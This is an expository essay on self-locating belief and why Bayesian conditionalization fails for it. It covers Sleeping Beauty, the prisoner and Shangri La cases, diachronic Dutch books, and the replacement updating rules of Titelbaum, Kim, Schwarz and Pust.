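# Self-locating belief and the failure of Bayesian conditionalization

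## Up to 2003: the rule for updating beliefs and the cases in which it fails

Bayesian epistemology treats beliefs as probabilities and studies how a rational person changes them as evidence comes in. Its standard rule for changing them, conditionalization, works well for beliefs about what the world is like, such as the age of a rock or the cause of a fever. It can fail for self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Suppose a woman looks at a reliable clock and is certain that it is 12:00. Five minutes later, she must be certain that it is 12:05 and give up her certainty that it is 12:00. Conditionalization cannot produce this change, even though she has made no mistake and forgotten nothing.

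Between 2000 and 2003, philosophers put forward cases in which uncertainty about the time, or about one's own memory, seems to change what a person should believe about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. These cases matter because the problem would be minor for the theory if it affected only beliefs about what time it is.

### Conditionalization and certainty

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty. At any one time a person's credences should obey the probability axioms: no credence is negative, a necessary truth has credence 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible things is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Conditionalization connects one time with the next. In the form that Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives it, someone who learns E, and nothing stronger, should move to

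new credence in A = Cr(A | E) = Cr(A & E) / Cr(E),

where Cr stands for her credences before she learned E. Someone who has rolled a fair die out of sight has credence 1/6 in a six. On learning that the number is even, she moves to (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. In effect she strikes out the three odd outcomes and scales up the rest until they sum to 1 again.

Two facts about the rule take a line each to prove:

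- If Cr(A) = 1 and Cr(E) > 0, then Cr(not-A & E) = 0, so Cr(A & E) = Cr(E) and Cr(A | E) = 1.
- If Cr(E) = 0, then Cr(A | E) = 0/0, which is undefined.

Conditionalizing on evidence that a person had thought possible therefore never removes a certainty, and the rule gives no answer for evidence with prior credence 0. At noon, the woman at the clock has credence 1 in "it is 12:00", so nothing she can conditionalize on will lower it. She then learns that it is 12:05, which had credence 0 at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) traces the failure to the rule's original purpose, which was to find the truth about hypotheses whose truth value doesn't change, such as those about the atomic number of lead. Jeffrey conditionalization, a generalization for evidence that makes nothing certain, also fails for hypotheses whose truth value changes.

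Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives a reason to count claims like "it is 12:00" as objects of belief, even though they are not true or false once and for all. He imagines two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. What they don't know can't be a fact about what their world is like, because they know all of those. Lewis concluded that beliefs should range over centered worlds, each consisting of a possible world together with a person and a time in it. The gods know which possible world they are in, but each is uncertain which person is at the center.

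Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change to accommodate self-locating belief, only the replacement of worlds with centered worlds. That seems right for a person's credences at a single moment, but not for how they change from one moment to the next. At noon, all of the woman's credence is on centered worlds whose time is 12:00, and at 12:05, all of it is on centered worlds whose time is 12:05. The two sets have no members in common, so conditionalization has no remaining credence to scale up.

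The natural fix is to leave beliefs about the time out of the rule and conditionalize only beliefs about uncentered facts, such as which horse won or how the coin landed. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2018) shows that this works for an agent who always knows what time it is and never forgets anything, since her credences in uncentered facts do change by conditionalization. The remaining question is whether it also works for people who lose track of the time.

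### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) brought it into philosophy from work on games with imperfect memory. On Sunday researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that erases her memory of it, so she can't tell one waking from another. She knows all this in advance. The question is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

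Elga answered 1/3. Beauty faces three centered possibilities: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), tails and Tuesday (T2).

- If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor either day, so P(T1) = P(T2).
- If she learned that it was Monday, she would be wondering about a fair coin that the researchers might just as well toss on Monday night. Her credence in heads would then be 1/2, so P(H1) = P(T1).
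- Three equal credences that sum to 1 are 1/3 each, so P(H1) = 1/3.

Over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of all wakings follow heads, which also supports the answer of one third. People who give this answer are called thirders.

David Lewis answered 1/2 in *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga* (2001). Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin and P(H1) stays at 1/2. T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and P(H1) rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. This is the Lewisian halfer's position, and it has an awkward consequence if the toss takes place on Monday night. After learning that it is Monday, Beauty is two-thirds confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads.

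A double halfer avoids that by holding a credence of 1/2 in heads both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. This means abandoning conditionalization, because the rule takes credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to a credence of 2/3 in heads. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, defends a "hybrid" model of this kind and grants that it appears to violate the rule. Beauty could hold 1/2 at both times and still follow the rule only by giving T2 a credence of 0, which Halpern calls "quite unreasonable".

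Halpern describes a variant that is awkward for thirders, in which heads has probability 0.99 but tails would bring 9,900 wakings. Elga's reasoning gives tails a weight of 0.01 × 9,900 = 99, against 0.99 for heads. Beauty therefore goes to sleep 99 percent sure of heads and wakes up 99 percent sure of tails, although she always knew that she would wake. Halpern also questions Elga's second step. Beauty's credence in heads *given that* it is Monday need not equal the credence she would have on *learning* that it is Monday, and in the original story nobody tells her the day.

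The 1/3 answer matters for the updating problem because Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday without her ruling out any possible world. She has not forgotten anything by then either, since the drug comes after the Monday waking. Elga explains the drop by saying that her location in time has become relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. On waking she gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so the weighted average is 1/3.

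A drop that Beauty can foresee conflicts with a principle called Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen put forward in *Belief and the Will* (1984). It requires that

Cr-now(A | Cr-later(A) = r) = r,

so that one's present credence in A equals the credence one expects to have later. The principle has an obvious appeal. If I am sure that tomorrow, thinking clearly and knowing more, I will doubt something, why wait? It also has a close tie to conditionalization. Suppose a person will learn exactly one of E1, ..., En and will conditionalize on it. By the probability axioms, Cr(A) is the sum of Cr(Ei) × Cr(A | Ei), which is just the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who is sure of updating by the rule on true evidence gets Reflection for free. A thirder, who on Sunday holds 1/2 and is certain of holding 1/3 on Monday, violates it.

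### The prisoner and the roads to Shangri La

The drug in Sleeping Beauty has not yet acted on Monday, and Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) makes it harder still to blame the drug for the failure of conditionalization. The paper's main contribution is a set of five cases, including Sleeping Beauty, and in the one Arntzenius credits to John Collins, nobody forgets anything. On Sleeping Beauty itself, Arntzenius sided with the thirders, using a comparison with dreaming.

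A prisoner has two clocks in his cell. Both run perfectly, but they stand an hour apart: when clock A reads 6 PM, clock B reads 7 PM. He knows that exactly one of them is right and gives each a credence of 1/2. He also knows that his jailers have tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the light in his cell goes out at midnight, and if it landed tails, it stays on. That makes four possible worlds, each with credence 1/4. At 11:30 PM, real time, the light is on in all four, and the prisoner's situation is this:

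| Right clock | Coin | What he sees at 11:30 PM | Worlds he cannot rule out | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads | A 11:30, B 12:30, light on | A-heads, A-tails, B-tails | 1/3 |
| A | tails | A 11:30, B 12:30, light on | A-heads, A-tails, B-tails | 1/3 |
| B | heads | A 10:30, B 11:30, light on | all four | 1/2 |
| B | tails | A 10:30, B 11:30, light on | all four | 1/2 |

In the top two rows, for all he knows, clock B is right and it is already 12:30 a.m. If it were, and the coin had landed heads, the light would be off, so seeing it on is some evidence for tails. In the bottom two rows neither clock has reached midnight, so the light is not evidence either way. Early in the evening, then, his expected credence in heads at 11:30 is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. His present credence is 1/2, as it should be for a fair coin, so Reflection fails by 1/12.

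At 11:30, his credence that clock B is right will be 1/3 (one world out of three) if clock A is right, and only then. So if he supposes now that he will have that credence, his current credence that clock B is right, given that supposition, should be 0.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) replied to Arntzenius within a year in *Stopping to Reflect*. Halpern reports and agrees with their point that the prisoner can't defer to his 11:30 self because he can't tell when it is 11:30. Reflection does hold for a moment he can recognize, the moment when clock A reads 11:30. He expects to find the light on with probability 3/4, in which case his credence in heads will be 1/3. With probability 1/4 he will find it off and be certain of heads. His expected credence in heads is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, as Reflection requires. His beliefs about the coin also follow conditionalization throughout,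 provided he takes as evidence the uncentered fact that the light was on when the clocks gave those readings. The case shows only that Reflection can't hold for every way of picking out a future time if a person may fail to notice that the time has come.

The case of the two roads to Shangri La is a more serious problem for conditionalization, and it involves no self-locating belief. Monks are taking a traveler to the city of Shangri La, and a fair coin decides the route. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and arrives with her memories intact. If it lands tails, she goes by sea, and on arrival the monks replace her memories of the voyage with false memories of a mountain journey. She knows the arrangement. The coin lands heads. On the mountain path, she sees the peaks and is certain that she is going by the mountains. Once she enters the city, she remembers the mountains, but she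 would have the same memories if she had come by sea. Arntzenius concludes that her credence that she came by the mountains should now be 1/2.

This rational fall of a credence from 1 to something lower is a certainty loss, and conditionalization cannot produce it. No clock is involved, and the belief concerns a historical fact about her route. Her memory is intact, and the only problem is that it might have been tampered with, in a world she once had conclusive reason to rule out. Reflection also fails. On the path, she is certain that her later credence will be 1/2, but she would be foolish to adopt it while there is a mountain in front of her.

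Someone who thinks that a genuine memory is better evidence than a perfect counterfeit, even when the two feel identical, could object that the traveler should keep a credence of 1. If evidence is whatever a person can tell from the inside, 1/2 looks unavoidable, and that answer is taken for granted in most of the later discussion.

Arntzenius traces the failures of conditionalization to two kinds of change in rational credence that it does not allow. Credences can *shift* as time passes, moving from centered worlds located at one time to centered worlds located at a later one, as they do for the woman at the clock. They can also *spread*. When a person could have had duplicates of her present experiences in some other possibility, credence returns to that possibility even if she had earlier excluded it, as it does at the gate of Shangri La. Conditionalization only removes possibilities and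 rescales the credences in the rest, so it never restores a possibility once it has been removed.

*Person moments make sense of anthropics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this diagnosis and argues that none of the same five cases requires anything beyond conditionalizing on evidence.

### Betting against a predictable change of mind

The standard defense of both principles is that anyone who violates them is open to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered at different times that each look fair to her when she takes them but together guarantee her a loss. Briggs sets out the book against someone who violates conditionalization. Suppose her credence in A given E is n, but on learning E she would change her credence in A to r. A bookie trades a bet on A, conditional on E, at the price n, and if E comes true he reverses the trade at the price r. He adds a small side bet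 on E, in which her credence is d, so that the same side gains d × (r − n) whatever happens. Van Fraassen's argument for Reflection uses the same bets, with "my later credence in A will be r" in place of E. If a foreseeable change of credence always loses money, perhaps the prisoner and the traveler are irrational after all.

At noon, the woman at the clock would pay nearly a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if it is now 12:00. At 12:05 she would pay nothing for a ticket with the same words on it. She can't lose by this, because the noon ticket has already won. A Dutch book requires one bet to be bought at one price and sold at another, but these tickets are different bets despite their identical wording, so pure shifting doesn't expose her to a Dutch book.

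The prisoner seems more vulnerable to a sure loss. Early in the evening he pays $6 for a ticket worth $12 if the coin landed heads. He also bets $1 at even odds that clock A is right. At 11:30 the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for whatever the prisoner then thinks it is worth. If clock A is right, he values it at $4, so he loses $2 on the ticket and wins $1 on the clock bet, a net loss of $1. If clock B is right, he sells the ticket for the $6 he paid and loses $1 on the clock bet.

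To run this scheme, however, the bookie must know when it is 11:30, and the prisoner doesn't. If the bookie instead acts when clock A reads 11:30, the profit vanishes, because the ticket sells for $4 three times in four and for $12 one time in four, which averages to the $6 the prisoner paid. The prisoner's loss therefore comes from trading with someone who has better information about the time. That is a reason to be careful about whom one bets with, but I don't see why it is a reason to change one's credences.

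Shangri La is similar. On the path, the traveler will pay up to $1 for a ticket worth $1 if she went by the mountains, and at the gate she will sell it for 50 cents. Suppose the bookie offers every arriving traveler 50 cents for such a ticket, whatever their route. A traveler who came by sea would then sell him one and keep the 50 cents, since the ticket would be worthless. Before the toss, this is a fair gamble, in which she loses 50 cents on heads and gains 50 cents on tails. To be sure of a profit, the bookie must make the offer only to people who came over the mountains, and add a side bet on the toss. He must therefore remember the route when the traveler can no longer trust her memory of it.

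Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds a related weakness in van Fraassen's argument, which works only if the bookie has infallible access to the agent's credences. Briggs objects to the argument's conclusion, on the grounds that a person who breaks conditionalization has an incoherent plan, while a person who breaks Reflection only suspects that she will fail to conditionalize later. Briggs calls this self-doubt, and it is often justified. The repaired principle, Distorted Reflection, sets the present credence at r − D, where D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence her evidence warrants. On the mountain path r is 1/2 and the warranted credence is 1, so D is −1/2 and the formula gives the correct answer, 1. This defends the traveler's credence on the path but not at the gate, where she does depart from conditionalization. For that case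 Briggs replies only that incoherence is sometimes inevitable.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the betting argument counts against people who obey Reflection. Christopher Hitchcock (2004) devised a Dutch book against anyone who stays at 1/2 on waking, and the bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. At every waking she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it landed heads. Her net result is −15 + 10 on heads and +15 − 10 − 10 on tails, so she loses $5 either way. Thirders violate Reflection, since their credence in heads drops predictably from 1/2 to 1/3, but Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, adds that a thirder who sizes her bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximizing the long-run growth of wealth, is immune to Dutch books.

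Halpern responds with a Dutch book against the thirder. On Sunday the thirder pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands heads. On waking she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 if it lands tails, and this second bet counts only once however often she accepts it. She too loses $5 either way. Which answer avoids a sure loss therefore depends on whether a bet made twice pays twice, and the Sleeping Beauty problem does not specify this.

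Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that a Lewisian halfer loses money even on bets whose terms are not in dispute. If Beauty holds this position, she will pay $15 on Sunday for a ticket worth $30 if tails, and $20 for a ticket worth $30 if heads once she learns that it is Monday. She spends $35 and collects $30 however the coin lands. Each bet takes place once, Beauty knows what day it is both times, and the bookie knows nothing that she doesn't.

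## 2008 to 2015: Titelbaum's and Kim's replacement rules

Conditionalization fails when a person rationally gives up a certainty. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) built a theory that applies the rule only to people who have kept all their certainties and covers everyone else indirectly. His 2013 book *Quitting Certainties* developed this theory into the Certainty-Loss Framework. Namjoong Kim instead replaced the rule with shifted Jeffrey conditionalization, and later argued that Titelbaum's theory gives conflicting answers to what is really a single puzzle. Both concluded that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should drop below 1/2 when she wakes.

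### Olga and the blinking clock

Olga wakes one morning and her clock is blinking 6 a.m. The blinking means the clock reset itself during the night, but she is sure it is off by a few hours at most. She dozes off, and when she wakes again the clock is blinking 2 p.m. How confident should she be that it is now afternoon?

She can't update by ordinary conditionalization, because at her first waking she gave credence 0 to "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", which makes every credence conditional on it undefined.

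Titelbaum's first rule, Limited Conditionalization, has one extra condition. If a person is still certain of everything she was certain of earlier, then

later credence in A = earlier credence in A, given everything she has become certain of since.

If she has lost even one certainty, the rule gives no answer. It avoids the absurd result for Olga only by leaving her without guidance. Because people constantly lose certainties about the time, the rule would hardly ever apply without some further principle.

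The further principle concerns the choice of language, meaning the set of sentences to which a model assigns credences. Suppose a small language has only timeless sentences, and a larger one adds sentences containing "now" or "today". Titelbaum's Proper Expansion Principle lets a result reached in the small language carry over to the large one, provided that each added sentence has, at each time, an equivalent in the small language, meaning a sentence that the person is certain has the same truth value. The equivalent can be a different sentence at different times.

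Olga's case meets the condition. At her first waking she is certain that "now" is the first time she wakes, and at her second waking she is certain that it is the second time. The small language contains sentences such as "the second time Olga wakes, it is afternoon". She loses no certainty about any of these, so Limited Conditionalization applies to them, and the result carries over:

credence at the second waking that it is now afternoon = credence at the first waking that her second waking is in the afternoon, given that the clock then reads 2 p.m.

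If she would have put that conditional credence at 0.9 as she fell asleep, then when she wakes and sees the clock she should be 0.9 confident that it is afternoon, which seems right.

When one equivalent works for the whole story, Titelbaum proves the Proper Expansion Principle from his other rules. He has no proof for stories in which the equivalent changes, as Olga's does, and there he relies mainly on the theory's success with examples that nobody disputes.

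Titelbaum also warns about languages that are too small. Suppose a woman hears that a fair die has come up odd. In a language whose only basic sentence is "the die came up 3", none of her certainties changes, so Limited Conditionalization leaves her credence in a 3 at 1/6. If "the die came up odd" is added, her credence rises to 1/3. He distrusts any result that disappears when a sentence is added to the language, a policy that later became the center of his dispute with Kim.

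Titelbaum notes that Limited Conditionalization can also handle Arntzenius's cases of threatened memory. The traveler to Shangri La loses a certainty between the mountain path and the gate, so comparing those two times gives no result. But she loses no timeless certainty between the moment before the coin toss and her arrival at the gate. She learns only that she arrives with memories of mountains, which she expected however the coin landed. Her credence that she came by the mountains is therefore 1/2, as Arntzenius said.

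### Sleeping Beauty with colored papers

Titelbaum's main target was what he calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, which holds that a person who learns only self-locating information should never respond by changing her credence in a claim that is not self-locating. The thesis is attractive. Suppose someone sits alone in the dark, with the phone unplugged, watching a film she has memorized. As the film runs, she learns only that time has passed, which seems to give her no reason to change her mind about anything in the wider world.

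Sleeping Beauty is the obvious test of Titelbaum's method, but a hard one, because when she wakes she has no timeless description that she is certain fits today, which may be Monday or Tuesday. On Titelbaum's account, the memory drug matters only because it takes such a description away. The problem has the same structure if the experimenters make a perfect copy of Beauty instead of drugging her, except that she then lacks such a description for "I" rather than for "today".

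One way around the difficulty is to suppose, as Elga did, that the experimenters tell her the day before she goes back to sleep.

- Between Monday morning and Monday night she loses no certainty. Her credence in heads on Monday night therefore equals her morning credence in heads given that it is Monday. This is higher than her plain morning credence, because she knows that on Tuesday heads would be impossible.
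- On Sunday night and on Monday night she knows what day it is, so "today" has a timeless equivalent both times. In timeless terms she has learned nothing between the two nights, and her credence in heads is the same.
- Her credence in heads on Monday morning is therefore lower than it was on Sunday.

This argument works without assuming that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely after tails, but it doesn't produce an exact number. To get one, Titelbaum changes the story in another way.

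In Technicolor Beauty, a friend on the research team rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If it comes up odd, he puts a red paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it comes up even, he swaps the colors. Beauty knows the plan. She wakes on Monday and sees, say, a red paper. She still doesn't know what day it is, but she is certain that today is the red-paper day, a description that picks out the same day whenever she uses it.

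On Sunday she was not certain that she would be awake on the red-paper day. After tails she would be, because she wakes on both days. After heads she would be only if the red paper came on Monday, which had probability 1/2. So her new credence in heads is

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

The natural objection is that the paper gives her evidence the original Beauty lacks. Titelbaum answers by considering the moment after she wakes and before she looks. Seeing blue would also take her to 1/3, so by Limited Conditionalization her credence in heads given either color is already 1/3. She is certain she will see one color or the other, so her credence in heads must be 1/3 before she looks, when she knows no more about the coin than the original Beauty does. To resist this argument, a halfer has to apply Halpern's distinction to the papers and separate Beauty's credence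 *given* red from her credence on *seeing* red.

### Discovery and mutation

Lewis's own position violates the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, which his defenders often appeal to. He held that Beauty's credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns only that it is Monday. Titelbaum credits this observation to Darren Bradley, who defends a weaker version of the thesis that avoids the problem.

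Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, distinguishes belief mutation from discovery. In belief mutation, a belief changes because the truth has changed. For example, a rider at the start of a rollercoaster is certain of soon reaching the top of the loop, and on arrival gains the new belief "I am at the top". A discovery resolves a real uncertainty, as when someone who is unsure where she is finds out. Bradley's version of the thesis covers only mutation. He thinks a person who makes a discovery should conditionalize on it in the normal way, even if this changes her credence in something that is not self-locating.

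For Beauty, this gives the Lewisian halfer's answers. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she wakes, because waking is a mutation, and rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, because that is a discovery.

Bradley and Titelbaum therefore disagree about whether an updating rule may skip over a time when the person's information was different. Titelbaum compares Sunday night with Monday night and sees a person who knew the day at both times and has merely moved from one to the other. Bradley requires that she not be uncertain of the day at any relevant time, and she was uncertain on Monday morning.

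Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that skipping causes trouble. In a blog post, *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty* (Schwarz 2008), he restates Titelbaum's theory as one formula:

new credence in A = old credence in "A at Z", given "E at Z",

where E is the new evidence and Z is a timeless description that the person is certain fits the present moment. Nothing stops Z from lying far in the future. Take the theory that each of us will have every humanly possible experience exactly once, which probably requires living forever. Any experience whatever would then count in favor of the theory, because the theory guarantees that the experience will happen at some time and its rivals don't. A person who followed the formula would grow steadily more confident of it with every experience.

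Under Schwarz's own rule, an agent looks ahead only to the next moment when information arrives, so this result doesn't follow. He later defended the rule in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012). The rule gives 1/2 for Beauty, at least if her Tuesday waking counts as later than her Monday one.

Schwarz also suspected that Titelbaum's theory contradicts itself. On Wednesday the experiment is over and Beauty remembers one waking. A comparison with Sunday puts her credence in heads at 1/2, while a comparison with Monday seemed to put it at 1/3. Titelbaum replied in the comments that her evidence is stronger on Wednesday than it was on Monday. Suppose the lights dimmed while she was awake on Monday. She knew then that she was awake on a day when the lights dimmed. By Wednesday she knows that they dimmed on the *last* day she was awake, which rules out a Monday dimming followed by a Tuesday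 waking. Heads and tails are then equally likely, so both comparisons give 1/2. Schwarz accepted the correction, but it doesn't help with the endless life, which still looks like a real problem for Titelbaum's approach.

### Updating worlds first and locations second

Someone who wants to keep the full Relevance-Limiting Thesis can build it into the updating rule. Halpern did so with a method that he developed from joint work with Mark Tuttle, and Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, defends a close relative called compartmentalized conditionalization. Meacham's version starts from an ur-prior, the credences that a person ought to have with no evidence at all, and has three steps:

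1. Set the credence of every centered world that conflicts with the present evidence to 0.
2. Among the possible worlds that still contain at least one live centered world, share out the credence in proportion to their ur-priors.
3. Within each world, divide its credence among its remaining centers, again in proportion to their ur-priors.

Suppose there are two worlds, A and B, each with two possible locations, and a person has credence 1/4 in each of the four centered worlds. New evidence then rules out one of the locations in A. If she treats all centered worlds alike and rescales, the remaining three get 1/3 each, and her credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. On Meacham's rule, her credence in A stays at 1/2 because the evidence has not ruled A out, and all of that credence goes to A's one remaining location.

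The rule starts again from the ur-prior each time, so it can restore possibilities that a person had once excluded, and it therefore handles the case of the traveler at the gate of Shangri La. It also prevents the mere passing of a minute from changing a person's credence in how a coin landed. On waking, Beauty has ruled out neither heads nor tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and it remains there when she learns that it is Monday, which makes her a double halfer.

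This creates a problem, because trivial details then affect Beauty's credence. In Technicolor Beauty the rule gives 1/3, because a red paper rules out the world in which the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Titelbaum points out that a fly buzzing into the room would have a similar effect. Suppose a fly has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing at each waking, independently. If Beauty sees one, she rules out every world in which no fly appears. The chance of at least one fly is 0.1 after heads and 0.19 after tails, so her credence in heads becomes 0.1 / 0.29, or about 0.34. If she sees no fly, the same reasoning gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or about 0.48. Her credence in heads falls whether or not she sees a fly. She can predict this as soon as she wakes, yet under the rule her credence should stay at 1/2 until she checks for flies.

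Real wakings are full of such details, and the less likely her exact experience is at any given waking, the closer the rule brings her credence to 1/3. A double halfer can reply that the original puzzle stipulates wakings that are exactly alike, so the answer there is 1/2. This reply is consistent, but it makes the answer depend on a condition that no actual experiment could meet.

Titelbaum's deeper objection is that the rule gives self-locating claims special treatment, when he thinks it should give that treatment to any claim about which certainty is lost. Some self-locating claims keep their truth value between two times and cause no difficulty, and memory loss can remove certainty about a plain historical fact.

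### Jeffrey conditionalization and Kim's rule

Richard Jeffrey's generalization of conditionalization might look like a simpler repair, since it lets people learn things without becoming certain of them. Let E1, ..., En be possibilities of which exactly one is true, and suppose that experience changes a person's credences in them to x1, ..., xn. Jeffrey conditionalization then sets

new credence in A = x1 × Cr(A | E1) + ... + xn × Cr(A | En).

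If a woman glimpses a die in poor light and becomes 0.7 confident that the number is even, her credence in a six becomes 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 0, or about 0.23.

This rule can't remove a certainty either. Suppose Cr(A) = 1. Then Cr(A | Ei) = 1 for every Ei that had a credence above 0. An Ei that had credence 0 must keep a weight of 0, because Cr(A | Ei) is undefined for it. The new credence in A is therefore the sum of the weights, which is 1. The woman who was sure at noon that it was 12:00 stays sure of it, however uncertain the evidence is.

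She also needs to shift her credences forward in time. Schwarz describes the general operation in *Belief update*. A shift of 24 hours gives "it is Monday" the credence that "it is Sunday" had before, and the person then conditionalizes on any new evidence. This leaves the question of how far she should shift her credences if she isn't sure how much time has passed.

Schwarz argues that a person's earlier expectations about how much time would pass should determine the shift, not their later sense of time. His example is a patient about to go into a coma, who is 90 percent confident that it will last a week and 10 percent confident that it will last a day. The patient knows that on waking it will feel as if a day has passed. Suppose that this feeling gives 90 percent to one day and 1 percent to a week, and that it sets the size of the shift. The one-week possibility then gets a weight of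 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the one-day possibility gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The patient wakes up about 91 percent confident that only a day has passed, because of a feeling he knew he would have in either case.

Kim (2009), in *Sleeping Beauty and shifted Jeffrey conditionalization*, rejects ordinary conditionalization for self-locating credences and replaces it with a new rule. His dissertation, *Sleeping Beauty and De Nunc Updating* (Kim 2010), tests that rule on several changes in Beauty's credences and then revises it. Kim suspects that the revised rule, General Shifted Jeffrey Conditionalization, is the general rule for tensed propositions, which can be true at one time and false at another.

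Kim defends the 2009 rule with an Expert Principle that he takes from Haim Gaifman. Spohn (2023) explains that, in Gaifman's sense, a credence function is an expert for you about A if your credence in A, given that the function assigns A the value x, is x. Under Reflection, you treat your future self as an expert in this sense. Schwarz shows how an updating rule can come from deferring to your past self instead. Suppose a person now has evidence E and remembers that, a moment ago, her credence that A would hold at the next moment, given that E would hold then, was x. If she trusts her earlier self, her credence in A should now be x.

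Kim derives from his rule what he calls the Lesser view, that Beauty's credence in heads on waking on Monday is below 1/2. He must then answer Lewis's challenge to explain how her credence can change when she has learned nothing new about what the world is like. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Kim (2012) compares her situation with a familiar puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had long known about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein presented general relativity in 1915, yet the drift still counted in the theory's favor. Daniel Garber's explanation was that scientists had newly learned that the theory entails the drift.

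Kim thinks that Beauty also learns how old evidence bears on a hypothesis. She knew on Sunday that she would wake with her memories of Sunday intact. On waking, she learns that either it is Monday, and her being awake today doesn't settle how the coin landed, or it is Tuesday, and her being awake today entails tails. If learning this kind of thing can change a credence, Lewis was wrong to assume that only new evidence about the world can do so.

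Kim admits that the same point undermines one common defense of Elga's argument, which holds that Beauty's credence in heads given that it is Monday must be 1/2 because she has learned nothing relevant. He tentatively suggests that it is 1/2 instead because the news that her waking settles nothing is purely negative, and so can't favor heads or tails. By Elga's weighted average, her overall credence in heads is then below 1/2. Kim does not conclude that it is 1/3, because he is unsympathetic to the further assumption Elga uses to derive that figure. A Lewisian halfer would reject the point about negative news, since on that view learning that it is Monday favors heads.

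### Kim's objection to Titelbaum

Kim agrees with Titelbaum that Beauty's credence in heads should fall, but he doesn't think Titelbaum's theory can establish it. In *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty*, Kim (2015) changes the story very slightly and applies the theory again, and this time it gives the halfer answer. He models the altered story in a small language with only timeless sentences, where Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes on Monday is the same as on Wednesday, when she knows what day it is. Kim argues that the two stories are too similar to justify different answers, so the theory must be wrong.

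Titelbaum had already restricted the Proper Expansion Principle to small languages that contain no context-sensitive sentences, after Sarah Moss published a counterexample in 2012. Kim points out that this restriction doesn't help here, because his own small language contains no such sentences.

Titelbaum replied in the same volume of the journal *Erkenntnis* that Kim's language omits a relevant sentence, "today is Monday". When Beauty wakes she is unsure whether it is true, and nothing in Kim's language is equivalent to it. When the sentence is added, the Proper Expansion Principle no longer applies and the halfer result disappears. Titelbaum's policy is to distrust any result that disappears when the language is expanded like this. He adds that every Bayesian has to choose which claims to include, and that his framework at least makes the choice explicit.

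Kim had anticipated this move and asked *why* Beauty has to take "today is Monday" into account. Titelbaum considers the demand for an explanation excessive. He says we can find out what rationality requires just by seeing that adding the sentence changes the results.

Kim also worries that a policy of adding sentences could leave the theory with no answer even where the answer was obvious. Even a Beauty who knows that it is Monday may not know whether it is 8 a.m. If "it is now 8 a.m. on Monday" is added to the language, she may have no timeless equivalent for that either. Titelbaum's 2008 paper handles such cases by enlarging the language again until it includes the missing equivalent. "Beauty's Monday waking is at 8 a.m." would work for the hour, provided that she knows the day. When she doesn't know the day, she has no such sentence for "today is Monday" unless something like a colored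 paper supplies one.

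## 2012 to 2026: Pust's argument that there was no earlier credence to update, and the replies

Titelbaum, Kim and Schwarz all say how a person should change a credence she held earlier. In *Conditionalization and Essentially Indexical Credence* (2012), Joel Pust argues that for beliefs about the present time there is no earlier credence to change. On his view, Beauty has no credence on Sunday, not even 0, in the thought she will later express as "today is Monday", because she can't think it yet. If he is right, conditionalization doesn't apply to her, so it doesn't give her a wrong answer.

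### Thoughts that last only a moment

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Conditionalization applies only if E, which is what the person has learned, was already among the things she had credences about.
2. Some of what people learn is essentially indexical, meaning that no description without "now", "today" or a similar word captures it.
3. A person can have a thought of this kind only at the time it is about.
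4. So before she learned E, she had no credence in it.
5. So conditionalization gives her no instruction about how to respond to E.

In John Perry's standard example for the second premise, a professor knows all along that a meeting starts at noon but gets up from his desk only when he realizes that it starts *now*.

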